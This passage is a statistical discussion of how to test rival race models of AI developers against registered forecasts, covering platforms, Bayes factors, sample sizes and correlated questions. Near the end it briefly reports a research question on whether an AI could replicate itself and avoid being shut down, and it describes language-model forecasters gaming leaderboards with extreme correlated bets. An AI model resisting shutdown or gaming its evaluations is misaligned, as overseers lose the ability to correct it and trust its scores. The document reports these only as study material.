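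Race models pose two difficulties for the method. First, it needs scores with a fixed range, which the log score lacks. Choe and Ramdas offer a rescaled version, and limiting forecasts to between 1% and 99% also gives the log score a fixed range. Second, the basic method assumes that each forecast comes just before its outcome, but race modellers register many overlapping forecasts months ahead. Choe and Ramdas have partial solutions for forecasts made several steps ahead, but they describe building a more powerful test and a confidence sequence for them as a challenging problem. A modeller can avoid this problem by registering each batch of forecasts after the previous batch has resolved, but this produces fewer results.

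*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends this approach to more than two models by keeping a running set of those that may still be the best. Its case studies are forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

### What forecasting platforms supply

A modeller could register and score forecasts alone, but a platform adds a timestamp, question wording and a judge that the modeller did not choose, and a forecast by people who have never seen the model. There are three kinds of platform.

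| Kind | Examples | Where the probability comes from | Main weakness for testing race models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play money | Manifold | The price at which people trade tokens | Carelessness costs little, and whoever writes a question usually resolves it |
| Real money | Kalshi, Polymarket | The price at which people trade dollars or cryptocurrency | Few people trade obscure or distant questions, and insiders can profit |
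| Scored | Metaculus, Good Judgment Open | A combination of the participants' forecasts | Participants can copy each other |

Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Markets reward profit instead, and traders are discouraged from betting on distant events because their money is tied up until the question resolves. At an interest rate of 5%, a contract certain to pay $1 in two years is worth about 91 cents today, so its price understates the probability unless the market pays interest on the stake. Some platforms lend traders money so that less of their own is tied up, but a trader's results then depend heavily on the terms of the loan.

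Scored platforms are therefore probably the best source of a baseline for most race questions, though real-money markets are probably better for a few prominent questions that resolve within months. Metaculus allows forecasts from bots, so a modeller could in principle give a race model its own account and have its forecasts timestamped and scored automatically.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run contests between professional forecasters and bots since 2024. In the latest contest, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Most bots were language models with software that searched the news for them. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

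Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten bots with the best results on the other questions into another. The bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 means giving the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did, such as 59.3% instead of 60%. In the previous such contest, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, which corresponds to a probability about 18% lower.

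The professionals won narrowly, and the difference could be chance. They beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, but many of the bot team's wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually had a higher total score than any single bot. The bots did relatively well on numerical questions and worse on multiple-choice ones, though there were only 21 and 9 of these, respectively.

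The contest's questions ranged from elections to sport, so the result may not hold for questions about AI developers alone. But for ordinary questions about the next few months, a team of bots now looks like a reasonable substitute for a human baseline. Metaculus's best in-house bot ran on GPT-5.1, which was not OpenAI's newest model at the time.

### Language models told to assume a race model

Language models are cheap and can forecast as often as needed, so they could also help with the hardest step, turning a race model into probabilities. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a similar approach for regulators, in which language models with access to developers' code and research notes would forecast the probability of specific disasters if development continued as planned. A high enough probability would trigger a pause.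 He argues that such forecasts can cover more events than prediction markets, where every contract needs its own traders. His analysis suggests that the best language models now roughly match the median member of the public but remain below superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

The modeller would give a language model the paper describing a race model, such as a pacing game, along with a registered question and recent news. The modeller would then ask it to assume that the race model is right and state a probability. Repeating this for each rival race model would produce dozens of comparable forecasts in an afternoon, even for race models that don't run in calendar time.

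There is no known published test of this approach on race models. A language model's answer may come from its general knowledge of AI companies instead of the race model. One check is to ask the same question without any race model. If the answer is 30% without one, 32% with the pacing game and 29% with a contest between safety and speed, adding a race model barely changed the answer, and the outcome will be weak evidence about either race model. If the answers with the two race models were instead 15% and 55%, they would be worth registering.

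Even then, the probabilities reflect a language model's reading of a theory, and it might misread the paper. When researchers had language models play a race game, some lost track of who was ahead. The choice of language model, its exact version and the prompt are therefore auxiliary assumptions, and belong in the registration. It would also be sensible to use several language models and check that they roughly agree.

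### Thin participation, insiders and copying

A platform's baseline is less reliable when participation is low, because one careless or eccentric forecaster can shift it. Kalshi's contract on pauses attracted little money, and Metaculus's conditional forecasts on a joint statement attracted few people. A record should therefore include the number of forecasters or the amount of money behind each baseline.

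Some traders in prediction markets about AI companies may already know the outcome. In February 2026, Wired reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff in a message that the company dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". According to the report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI did not name the employee or give details of the trades.

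According to the same Wired report, the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts around events at OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The pattern suggests insider trading but does not prove it, because the account holders are anonymous.

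Kalshi can link trades to people more easily. In February 2026, it announced that it had caught an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast trading about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success, and his employer fired him the following week (Pollard, 2026). Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie (2026), *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). But Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that prediction markets have also courted insiders because their bets carry information.

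Insider trading makes a price more accurate but a worse baseline, because a race model that loses to a price set by OpenAI's own staff may still be good. The trades before the browser launch came only hours ahead, so a price taken months earlier is much less likely to contain inside information. This is another reason to compare all forecasts as of the registration date.

Copying the crowd's forecast is a bigger threat to the test. Metaculus says that people could get decent scores by repeating the crowd's forecast, which it often hides when a tournament question opens. Abaluck, by contrast, recommends that his regulators' forecasts use market prices as one input. That is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it would spoil a comparison of race models. Suppose one race model implies a 60% chance of an event and another implies 10%, while the crowd's forecast is 30%. If the event happens, the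 Bayes factor in favour of the first model is 6. If both modellers had given the crowd 90% of the weight, they would have registered 33% and 28%, and the factor would be only about 1.2. Modellers should therefore register their probabilities before the crowd's forecast is visible, or at least publish the version that ignores it.

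## How many resolved forecasts does it take to tell two models apart?

The number depends mainly on how far apart the two models' probabilities are. If one race model gives every event a 70% chance and the other gives 30%, about 17 independent events will usually show which is right. If they give 55% and 45%, it takes nearly 300. Events involving AI developers are rarely independent, since one summit or incident can settle a dozen forecasts, so the real numbers are probably several times higher.

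### The evidence in one question

Suppose one model gives an event probability p and another gives it probability q. The Bayes factor for the first model over the second starts at 1. The forecast multiplies it by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. With 70% and 30%, each Yes multiplies the Bayes factor by 2.33 and each No divides it by 2.33.

The logarithms of these multipliers add up from question to question, which makes them easy to average. If the first model is right, a Yes comes up with probability p, so the log of the Bayes factor grows on average by

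D = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

per question. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, and it equals the gap between the two models' expected log scores. For 70% against 30%, it is 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339.

How much evidence to require is a choice. Someone who gives each model a 50% chance needs a Bayes factor of 20 to reach 95% for the better model. Since ln 20 is 3.00 and 3.00/0.339 is 8.8, that takes about nine questions on average. Someone who starts at 10 to 1 against the better model needs a factor of 200 to reach 95%, or about 16 questions.

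However, nine questions often won't be enough. The right model needs at least seven Yes answers out of nine to reach 20 to 1, and it has only a 46% chance of getting them. The wrong model has a 10% chance of being ahead.

To be 80% sure of reaching 20 to 1, the modeller has to allow for luck. The standard deviation of the log factor on a single question is

S = √(p(1 − p)) × |ln(p/q) − ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))|

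After n questions, the log factor has a mean of nD and a standard deviation of S√n. Its distribution is roughly normal, so it has about an 80% chance of being higher than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The required n therefore satisfies nD − 0.84·S√n = 3.00. For 70% against 30%, S is 0.777 and n is about 17.

| Right model's forecast | Rival's forecast | Average evidence per question (D) | Questions to reach 20 to 1 on average | Questions for an 80% chance of 20 to 1 |
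|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.339 | 9 | 17 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.081 | 37 | 72 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.020 | 149 | 292 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.021 | 145 | 304 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.017 | 179 | 328 |

The last column is approximate because the number of Yes answers must be a whole number. In the first row, the exact chance of reaching 20 to 1 is 82% with 16 questions, 78% with 17 and 86% with 18.

Halving the gap between the forecasts roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. For forecasts on either side of 50%, D is about twice the square of the gap, so a gap of 20 percentage points gives 0.08 and a gap of 10 points gives 0.02.

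The last two rows show that questions about rare events do little to separate two models. Forecasts of 10% and 5% are as hard to tell apart as forecasts of 55% and 45%, even though 10% implies twice as many events as 5%. If the 10% forecast is right, only one question in ten resolves Yes. A Yes doubles the Bayes factor in favour of the higher forecast, while each No moves it only about 5% towards the lower one. Many questions about pauses and treaties have been of this kind.

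A judge who scores questions one at a time can stop as soon as the factor reaches 20. With 70% against 30%, this happens when the right model has four more correct answers than its rival, which takes ten questions on average. As in the betting test described earlier, the wrong model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In practice, questions with the same deadline resolve together, so stopping early saves fewer questions.

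For two models with fixed probabilities, no score can tell them apart with fewer questions than the log score at the same error rates. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, credit this result to Neyman and Pearson, who proved it in 1933. They also warn that a proper scoring rule can miss real errors in a small sample, because properness only concerns the average score.

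### When the questions differ

Real models disagree strongly on some questions and hardly at all on others. The modeller can still compute D for each question and sum the results, because the evidence adds across questions. Suppose that in a year of 36 independent questions, two models assign probabilities of 70% and 30% to six of them, and 55% and 45% to the other thirty. The six questions contribute 2.03 and the thirty contribute 0.60, so more than three quarters of the total comes from the six. The total of 2.63 is just short of the 3.00 needed for 20 to 1 on average.

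Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calls this total the KL budget. Lee studies how to tell which of two AI models people prefer when they compare the models' answers, but the same arithmetic applies here. He proves that, with a budget of K, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss is at least half of e^(−K) for any test. The inequality behind his proof holds for any two models. If the two models gave probabilities of 55% and 45% on all 36 questions, K would be 0.72 and the two error rates would add up to at least 24%. The best test's error rates would add up to about 55%, and a coin flip's to 100%.

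If people prefer one AI model 56% of the time, Lee's formula requires about 730 judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. A comparison with 500 judgments that finds no preference therefore mostly shows that 500 were too few. Lee also finds that when the evidence is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgments helps much. Race modellers are in a better position because both models' probabilities are on record. Before the first deadline, they can calculate how many resolved forecasts they need and whether the test has any chance of telling the models apart.

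### Why published estimates are larger

Nikos Bosse's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, published by Metaculus, uses a simulation to compare a perfect forecaster with several imperfect ones. Bosse drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1, then drew each outcome according to its true probability. The perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities, and the others reported them with random noise. Bosse added the noise to the logarithm of the odds because going from 94.5% to 99.5% is a far bigger change of mind than going from 50% to 55%. He repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times and compared the log scores with a t-test, a standard test of whether an average difference could be zero.

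The perfect forecaster's log score averaged 0.501 and the noisiest forecaster's averaged 0.581. This gap of 0.080 per question is almost exactly the expected gap between forecasts of 60% and 40% when the true probability is 60%. In contests of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose forecasts were 6.5 percentage points off on average, beat the perfect one in about 24% of these contests.

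The t-test did even worse, finding a significant difference less than half the time with 100 questions and what Bosse calls a fairly large difference in performance. The table above looks much more optimistic, giving 72 questions for an 80% chance of success with 60% against 40%.

The discrepancy arises mainly because the two methods compare the true rate of the event, 60%, with different alternatives. The Bayes factor compares it with 40%. The t-test checks whether the two forecasters could be equally good, which they would be if the event happened 50% of the time. That is only 10 points from the true rate, while 40% is 20 points away, so it is harder to rule out. The t-test would need about 188 questions instead of 72 for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.

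MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, reaches similar figures with the Brier score. If every event has a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is always ten points off still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. By MacKay's rule, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. With a typical difference of ten points and 100 questions, a lead of less than about 0.02 could easily be luck. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over a runner-up who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

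The largest estimates come from *Foresight Arena*, the benchmark that records AI agents' forecasts on a blockchain. The paper estimates how many predictions an agent needs to show that its Brier score is better than the market price's.

| True lead over the market price (Brier score) | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.008 | about 2,200 |
| 0.003 | about 15,500 |

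These figures assume a one-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detecting the lead, events with a true probability of 50%, and an agent whose forecasts differ from the market's by 15 points. The number of predictions needed is then about 0.139 divided by the square of the lead. In the paper's simulation, which did not test real agents, most agents led or trailed the market by about 0.002 to 0.008. Three agents beat the market over about 350 predictions, but none by a statistically significant margin.

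This is partly because the leads are so small. If the true probability is 60%, forecasts of 60% and 40% differ by 0.04 in expected Brier score, which is between five and thirteen times the leads in the last two rows.

The number of forecasts needed also depends on the assumed 15-point disagreement. If the agent leads by only 0.003 while disagreeing with the market by 15 points, both must be wrong. For example, if the true probability is 50%, the market's forecast might be 58.5% and the agent's 43.5%. Their errors are nearly equal, so the agent's average lead is small, but the difference between their scores varies a lot from question to question. If the agent's forecasts instead matched the true probabilities, a lead of 0.003 would mean that the market was off by about 5.5 points, and about 2,100 forecasts would be enough.

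The *Foresight Arena* figures are therefore closer to the number of forecasts needed to show that a race model is better than a good crowd. Telling apart two race models that flatly contradict each other takes far fewer. Researchers could show within a few years that a model beats its rival and still have no prospect of showing that it beats the platform median.

Real contests have the same limits. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating together. With that many questions, the smallest improvement the study had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.023 to 0.061 in log score, depending on how much the changes varied from question to question. The gap between forecasts of 55% and 45% is only 0.020, which would have been too small to detect reliably in any of the study's four set-ups.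 *The copier line* reports a similar problem with *ForecastBench*, a running benchmark for AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparisons of the leading AI systems with superforecasters gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.41, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

### When one event settles many questions

So far, every question has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that ten questions about US and Chinese policy all resolve Yes if a summit succeeds and No if it fails. One model gives each question a 70% chance of Yes, the other gives 30%, and the summit succeeds. Multiplying the ten factors of 2.33 gives a Bayes factor of almost 4,800. But a single event decided all ten questions, so the correct factor is 2.33.

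Most groups of questions fall somewhere between complete dependence and none. Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as households or villages, use a formula for the effective number of questions, the number of independent ones that would carry as much evidence:

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two questions in the same group. If each question has a 50% chance of resolving Yes and ρ = 0.5, then once one resolves Yes, any other question in its group has a 75% chance of resolving Yes.

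The formula follows from adding up variances. If each outcome has variance v, the sum of m independent outcomes has variance mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the total to mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The variance is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, so the test needs that many times as many questions to be equally precise.

If 60 questions fall into six groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 60 resolved forecasts then provide about as much evidence as 60/5.5, or about 11, independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the effective number would be about 21, and with ρ = 1 it would be six, one for each group.

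Writing more questions about the same six events barely raises the effective number. A hundred questions on each event, 600 in all, give an effective number of just under 12, and it cannot exceed 12 however many more are added if ρ stays at 0.5. Spreading the original 60 questions over twelve events, five to each, raises it to 20.

Ignoring these links makes a result look much stronger than it is. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares methods of predicting demand in a marketplace with 5,779 buyers. In a test on 126 forecast errors for the whole market, none of the methods was significantly better than a simple baseline. In the same test on tens of thousands of errors for individual buyers, almost every difference was significant. But the errors for all the buyers covered the same months, and one shock to demand could affect thousands of buyers at once. A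 race modeller who writes forty questions about the clauses of twelve safety frameworks could easily make the same mistake.

A forecaster can also exploit the links between questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who has to answer many questions about US politics in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the 2024 election. If the election is a toss-up, the forecaster could choose one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had won. The forecaster would do extremely well half the time, and would be much more likely to rank first than someone who reports honest probabilities.

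The log score penalizes this gamble on average but doesn't prevent it. Suppose ten questions all depend on one toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% on each, for a total score of 6.9. A gambler who says 90% on each scores either 1.1 or 23.0. The gambler's average is much worse, but a table that lists only the winner will show the gambler half the time. If several race models compete, the most extreme one could win in the same way.

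The best solution is for each model to give a probability for every combination of answers to a group of questions. The Bayes factor is then exact, even if the questions are related. A modeller can get these probabilities from a simulation by counting the runs in which each combination occurred. They often differ from the product of the separate forecasts. In the earlier example of Developers A and B, the chance that B loosens a commitment in a six-month window was 33%. If two such windows were independent, the chance of a loosening in both would be 11%. But B's delay and its sensitivity to delay are the same in both windows, so values that make a loosening likely in the first also make it likely in the second, and the model's probability is about 15%.

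Separate scores also can't test what a model implies about the links. Marcotte and colleagues give the example of a solar plant manager who must promise a certain amount of electricity a day ahead. A forecast may be accurate for each plant but miss that neighbouring plants share the same weather, so the manager might rely on plants that all fail together. Suppose two models each give developers A and B a 30% chance of pausing in a given half-year. One model implies that they always pause together, and the other implies that they decide independently. The models will always score the same on the two separate questions, but the first gives a 30% chance that both will pause and the second gives 9%. If the first model is right and the judge scores the combination of answers, each half-year adds 0.61 to the log factor on average, so five half-years would be enough to reach 20 to 1 on average.

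The formula for the effective number is an approximation. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) also reports that a data set's effective size depends on what is being estimated. In one of its experiments, the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Likewise, a set of race questions may separate one pair of models better than another. If a successful summit would favour the racing model on five questions and the pacing model on five others, the effects would partly cancel, and ρ would be misleading.

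### How many years that takes

A busy year like 2026 yields about 36 usable questions after annulments, and a quiet one perhaps 20. The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1, divided by the effective number in a busy year. Nobody has measured ρ for questions about AI developers, so the table shows three possibilities, with questions in groups of ten in the second and third.

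| Right model's forecast and rival's | Independent questions (36 a year) | ρ = 0.2 (about 13 a year) | ρ = 0.5 (about 6.5 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60% and 40% | 2 years | 6 years | 11 years |
| 55% and 45% | 8 years | 23 years | 45 years |
| 10% and 5% | 8 years | 24 years | 46 years |

If every year were quiet, each figure would be 1.8 times as long. The figures also cover only the time needed to ask enough questions, not the time the last batch takes to resolve.

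The first column is almost certainly too optimistic, because a handful of companies and two governments decide most of these questions. Assuming ρ = 0.5 in groups of ten may be too pessimistic, since a clause in Anthropic's safety framework and a Chinese export control are largely unrelated. One to six years seems a reasonable estimate of the time needed to tell apart two models that differ by 20 to 40 points on every question, or up to eleven years if the questions are strongly correlated.

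Few pairs of race models will disagree that much on every question. In the mixed example, the models differed by 40 points on six questions and by 10 points on thirty, and a year of independent questions yielded evidence worth 2.63. If strong links between questions reduce that by the factor of 5.5, a year yields 0.48, and reaching 20 to 1 takes more than six years on average instead of just over one. At 36 independent questions a year, collecting the 2,200 to 15,500 predictions in *Foresight Arena* would take roughly 60 to 430 years.

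Companies and modellers may both change a great deal in six years. If a modeller amends a model every year, no version accumulates enough resolved forecasts unless it stays on the record and keeps making forecasts after the next version appears.

### When neither model is right

The calculations above assume that one of the two models gives the true probabilities, which no race model is likely to do. If the true probability is r, the log of the Bayes factor grows on average by

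r·ln(p/q) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

per question. If this is positive, the first model wins in the long run, however bad it is. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's two weather forecasters, who say 60% and 10% when it rains on half of all days, show how fast this can happen. The log factor grows by 0.49 a day, so after about six days the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of a forecaster who is ten points off.

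The log score heavily penalises giving a very low probability to an event that then happens, so the winning model may not be the closer one in percentage points. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 25% beats one of 1%, although 1% is closer, and the likelihood ratio in its favour reaches 20 to 1 after about 42 questions on average.

The most misleading case is when both models are equally wrong. Suppose one forecasts 70% on every question, the other forecasts 30%, and the true probability is 50%. The log Bayes factor doesn't grow on average, but each answer multiplies or divides the Bayes factor by 2.33, so luck alone can give either model a large lead. After 36 independent questions, there is a 62% chance that one of the models leads by at least 20 to 1, and after 100 questions the chance is 76%.

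A judge can guard against this by checking each model against its own forecasts. If the 70% model is right, about 25 of the 36 questions should resolve Yes, and 95% of the time the number should be roughly between 20 and 31. But 20 Yes answers are also just enough to give that model a lead of more than 20 to 1, so with 36 questions the check would almost never catch the lucky winner. With 100 questions, the model would need at least 61 Yes answers to pass, which has only about a 2% chance of happening if the true probability is 50%.

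A simpler precaution is to score a baseline alongside the two models. In this example, a baseline that forecasts 50% on every question gains an average of 0.087 per question on each model, so its lead over each would reach 20 to 1 after about 34 questions on average. The judge could then report that one race model beat the other and that the baseline beat both.

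## Which questions separate whole families of models?

A question separates two families well if the models within each family roughly agree on the answer but the two families disagree. Few questions meet both conditions. A family contains many parameter settings, and often several models with different details, so its forecast is a weighted average over them. If the members disagree a lot, the average tends to be near 50% in either family.

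### When members of the same family disagree

Suppose a family of racing models has three equally likely members, which give an event probabilities of 20%, 60% and 80%, and a family of pacing models has three equally likely members, which give it 20%, 40% and 80%. Averaging the members gives a forecast of 53% for the racing family and 47% for the pacing family. The members' forecasts span 60 percentage points, but the two families' forecasts are less than seven points apart. With forecasts this close, it would take about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct family. If the families' forecasts were 70% and 30%, it would take 17.

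That figure assumes that a different member could be right on each question. More realistically, one member would be right on every question of the same kind, because a parameter such as enmity probably doesn't change from month to month. The answers then also show which member is right, which can help or hurt:

- If the true rate is 60%, only the racing family has a member that matches it. After 100 questions with 60 Yes answers, the outcomes are about 3,000 times as probable under the racing family.
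- If the true rate is 80%, both families have a matching member. After ten questions with eight Yes answers, the Bayes factor is 1.35 in favour of the racing family. After 100 questions with 80 Yes answers, it is 1.0001, so the extra ninety questions have removed what little evidence there was.

Averaging the forecasts of published race models can hide disagreement between them. Among models of rival states, a sharp rise in the estimated danger can make both states pause in the moratorium model but never does in the pre-emption model. If a modeller translates these results into pause probabilities of 80% and 20% and weights them equally, the family's forecast is 50%. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game can produce nearly the same forecast on its own, because firms may either race or pace at intermediate levels of danger.

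### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a family as a whole gave to the outcomes that occurred. To calculate it, the modeller works out the probability of the outcomes under each parameter setting and averages the results, weighting each setting by its prior probability:

p(outcomes | family) = Σ p(outcomes | setting) × p(setting | family)

The Bayes factor between two families is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. With a simulation, the modeller can estimate each marginal likelihood by drawing thousands of settings from the registered priors and averaging the likelihood over them.

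This averaging penalises a family that permits every outcome. Suppose ten questions of the same kind resolve. A strict family gives each a 70% chance of Yes. A loose family treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so it gives every number of Yes answers from zero to ten the same probability, 1 in 11.

| Yes answers out of ten | Probability under the strict family | Probability under the loose family | Bayes factor |
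|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 10 for the loose family |
| 5 | 10.3% | 9.1% | 1.1 for the strict family |
| 7 | 26.7% | 9.1% | 2.9 for the strict family |
| 9 | 12.1% | 9.1% | 1.3 for the strict family |

If seven questions resolve Yes, one member of the loose family also gives 70% and fits just as well. But that member had hardly any weight beforehand, so it adds little to the family's marginal likelihood. The Akaike criterion makes a similar correction by counting parameters. The marginal likelihood doesn't require a parameter count, so it can also cover choices that aren't numbers, such as which payoff function to use, as long as the modeller gave each option a weight.

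The size of the penalty depends on the priors. If the loose family had spread its weight only over rates from 60% to 80%, it would have given seven Yes answers a probability of 24.7%, almost as high as the strict family's. A modeller who chooses the priors after seeing the answers can therefore avoid most of the penalty. But a modeller who allows every value out of modesty, when the theory implies a narrow range, will make the family look worse than it is.

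A family can also win this comparison and still be bad. Box (1982) argued that Bayes' theorem can help judge the relative plausibility of several models but cannot do the most essential part of criticising them, because it is conditional on the models under consideration. *Discrimination and Criticism of Single-Response Models* (Henson, Box and Stewart, 1996) therefore develops formulas for both the probability and the adequacy of rival models. But an adequacy check is a weak test of a loose family, because almost any number of Yes answers is unsurprising under it.

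### Ranking questions in advance

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, proposed a sequential procedure for choosing experiments when several theories are still possible. The procedure is meant for research that aims to find the mechanism behind a phenomenon, not just to estimate an output. The experimenter runs the experiment expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is right, updates the models' probabilities, and picks again. Chick, in *Design of follow-up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation*, describes their criterion as an application of Shannon information, the standard measure of uncertainty.

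For a yes-or-no question to which two families give probabilities p and q, the expected evidence is

E = ½ (p − q) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the case where the first family is right and the case where the second is. For 70% and 30%, it is 0.339, as before. With more than two models, Box and Hill's criterion adds up the evidence for every pair and weights each pair by the product of the two models' current probabilities. A pair that includes a nearly refuted model counts for little, so the best question can change as results come in.

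*Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments* (Sidik, 1972) comes closer to the problem of families. It gives each linear model a prior probability and each model's parameters a prior distribution. When a stopping rule ends the sampling, the experimenter chooses the model with the highest posterior probability. Sidik assumes normal distributions and a known error variance, but a race modeller usually can't, and would have to estimate each family's average by simulation.

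Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a stricter criterion in 1975. They assumed that one model is true and looked for the experiment in which its rival does worst, even with the rival's parameters adjusted to fit as well as possible. In the example with three members in each family, if the racing member that gives 60% is right, the closest pacing member gives 40%, so in the long run each question adds an average of 0.081 to the log Bayes factor. If the racing member that gives 80% is right, the pacing family has an identical member and the questions add nothing. This criterion suits race models because their defenders can easily say that other parameter values would have predicted the outcome.

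Race modellers can't run experiments on companies, but they can choose which events to ask about, with which deadlines and under which conditions. Conditions can partly replace experimental control by limiting a question to cases where two families of models should make different predictions, such as developers far behind the leader.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed two measures for choosing questions about AI risk. Both measure how an answer would affect people's views on an "ultimate question" that won't resolve for decades.

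Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define it as

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here U is the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, c is the nearer event, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dividing by the person's total uncertainty about U gives a percentage, where 100% would be as informative as learning the answer to U. An event that would change someone's mind completely but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

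The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. If an event with a 20% chance of happening occurs, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%; otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The value of information is then 0.029, about 5% of the maximum of 0.562.

Value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question should reduce a disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is the improvement in log score that each could expect from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, counted in both directions. Value of discrimination is their current disagreement minus the disagreement expected once they know the answer. Calculating the expected disagreement requires a probability for each answer. The two people may also disagree about that probability, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. If one says a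 yes answer is 60% likely and the other says 15%, the result is 34%. A negative value of discrimination means that the answer is expected to drive them further apart.

Box and Hill's approach amounts to a value-of-information calculation in which U is "the first family is right". Suppose two families start at 50% each. A question has 12% of the maximum value of information if the families give it probabilities of 70% and 30%, but only 0.7% if they give it 55% and 45%. McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters often gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their other answers and had to revise them. The race modeller avoids this problem by calculating the families' updates with Bayes' rule.

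### Two small studies

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 participants and described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, whose median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and their median was 25%. Over eight weeks, participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions whose answers might change minds, and the participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them.

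One of the best questions resolving by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could, for example, replicate itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. By the end of the project, the two sides' medians were 0.12% and 20%, and several participants attributed changes in their forecasts to outside events such as new interest from regulators.

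The figure may be low partly because the group missed better questions, but Rosenberg and colleagues also give reasons to expect a low figure. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising above 1%, so most of a sceptic's expected updates must be small. People may also interpret the same answer differently. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already fears AI will imagine an alarming case, while a sceptic will imagine a technicality. The institute adds that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

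Race models should be easier to separate by 2030 than these two groups, because the models are about how competitors behave now, while the project asked about a catastrophe that could happen at any time in the next 77 years.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk, for about an hour each. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's estimate of extinction risk. The interviewers and several colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and the researchers used these and other ratings to choose a smaller set for longer forecasts. For comparison, they took popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

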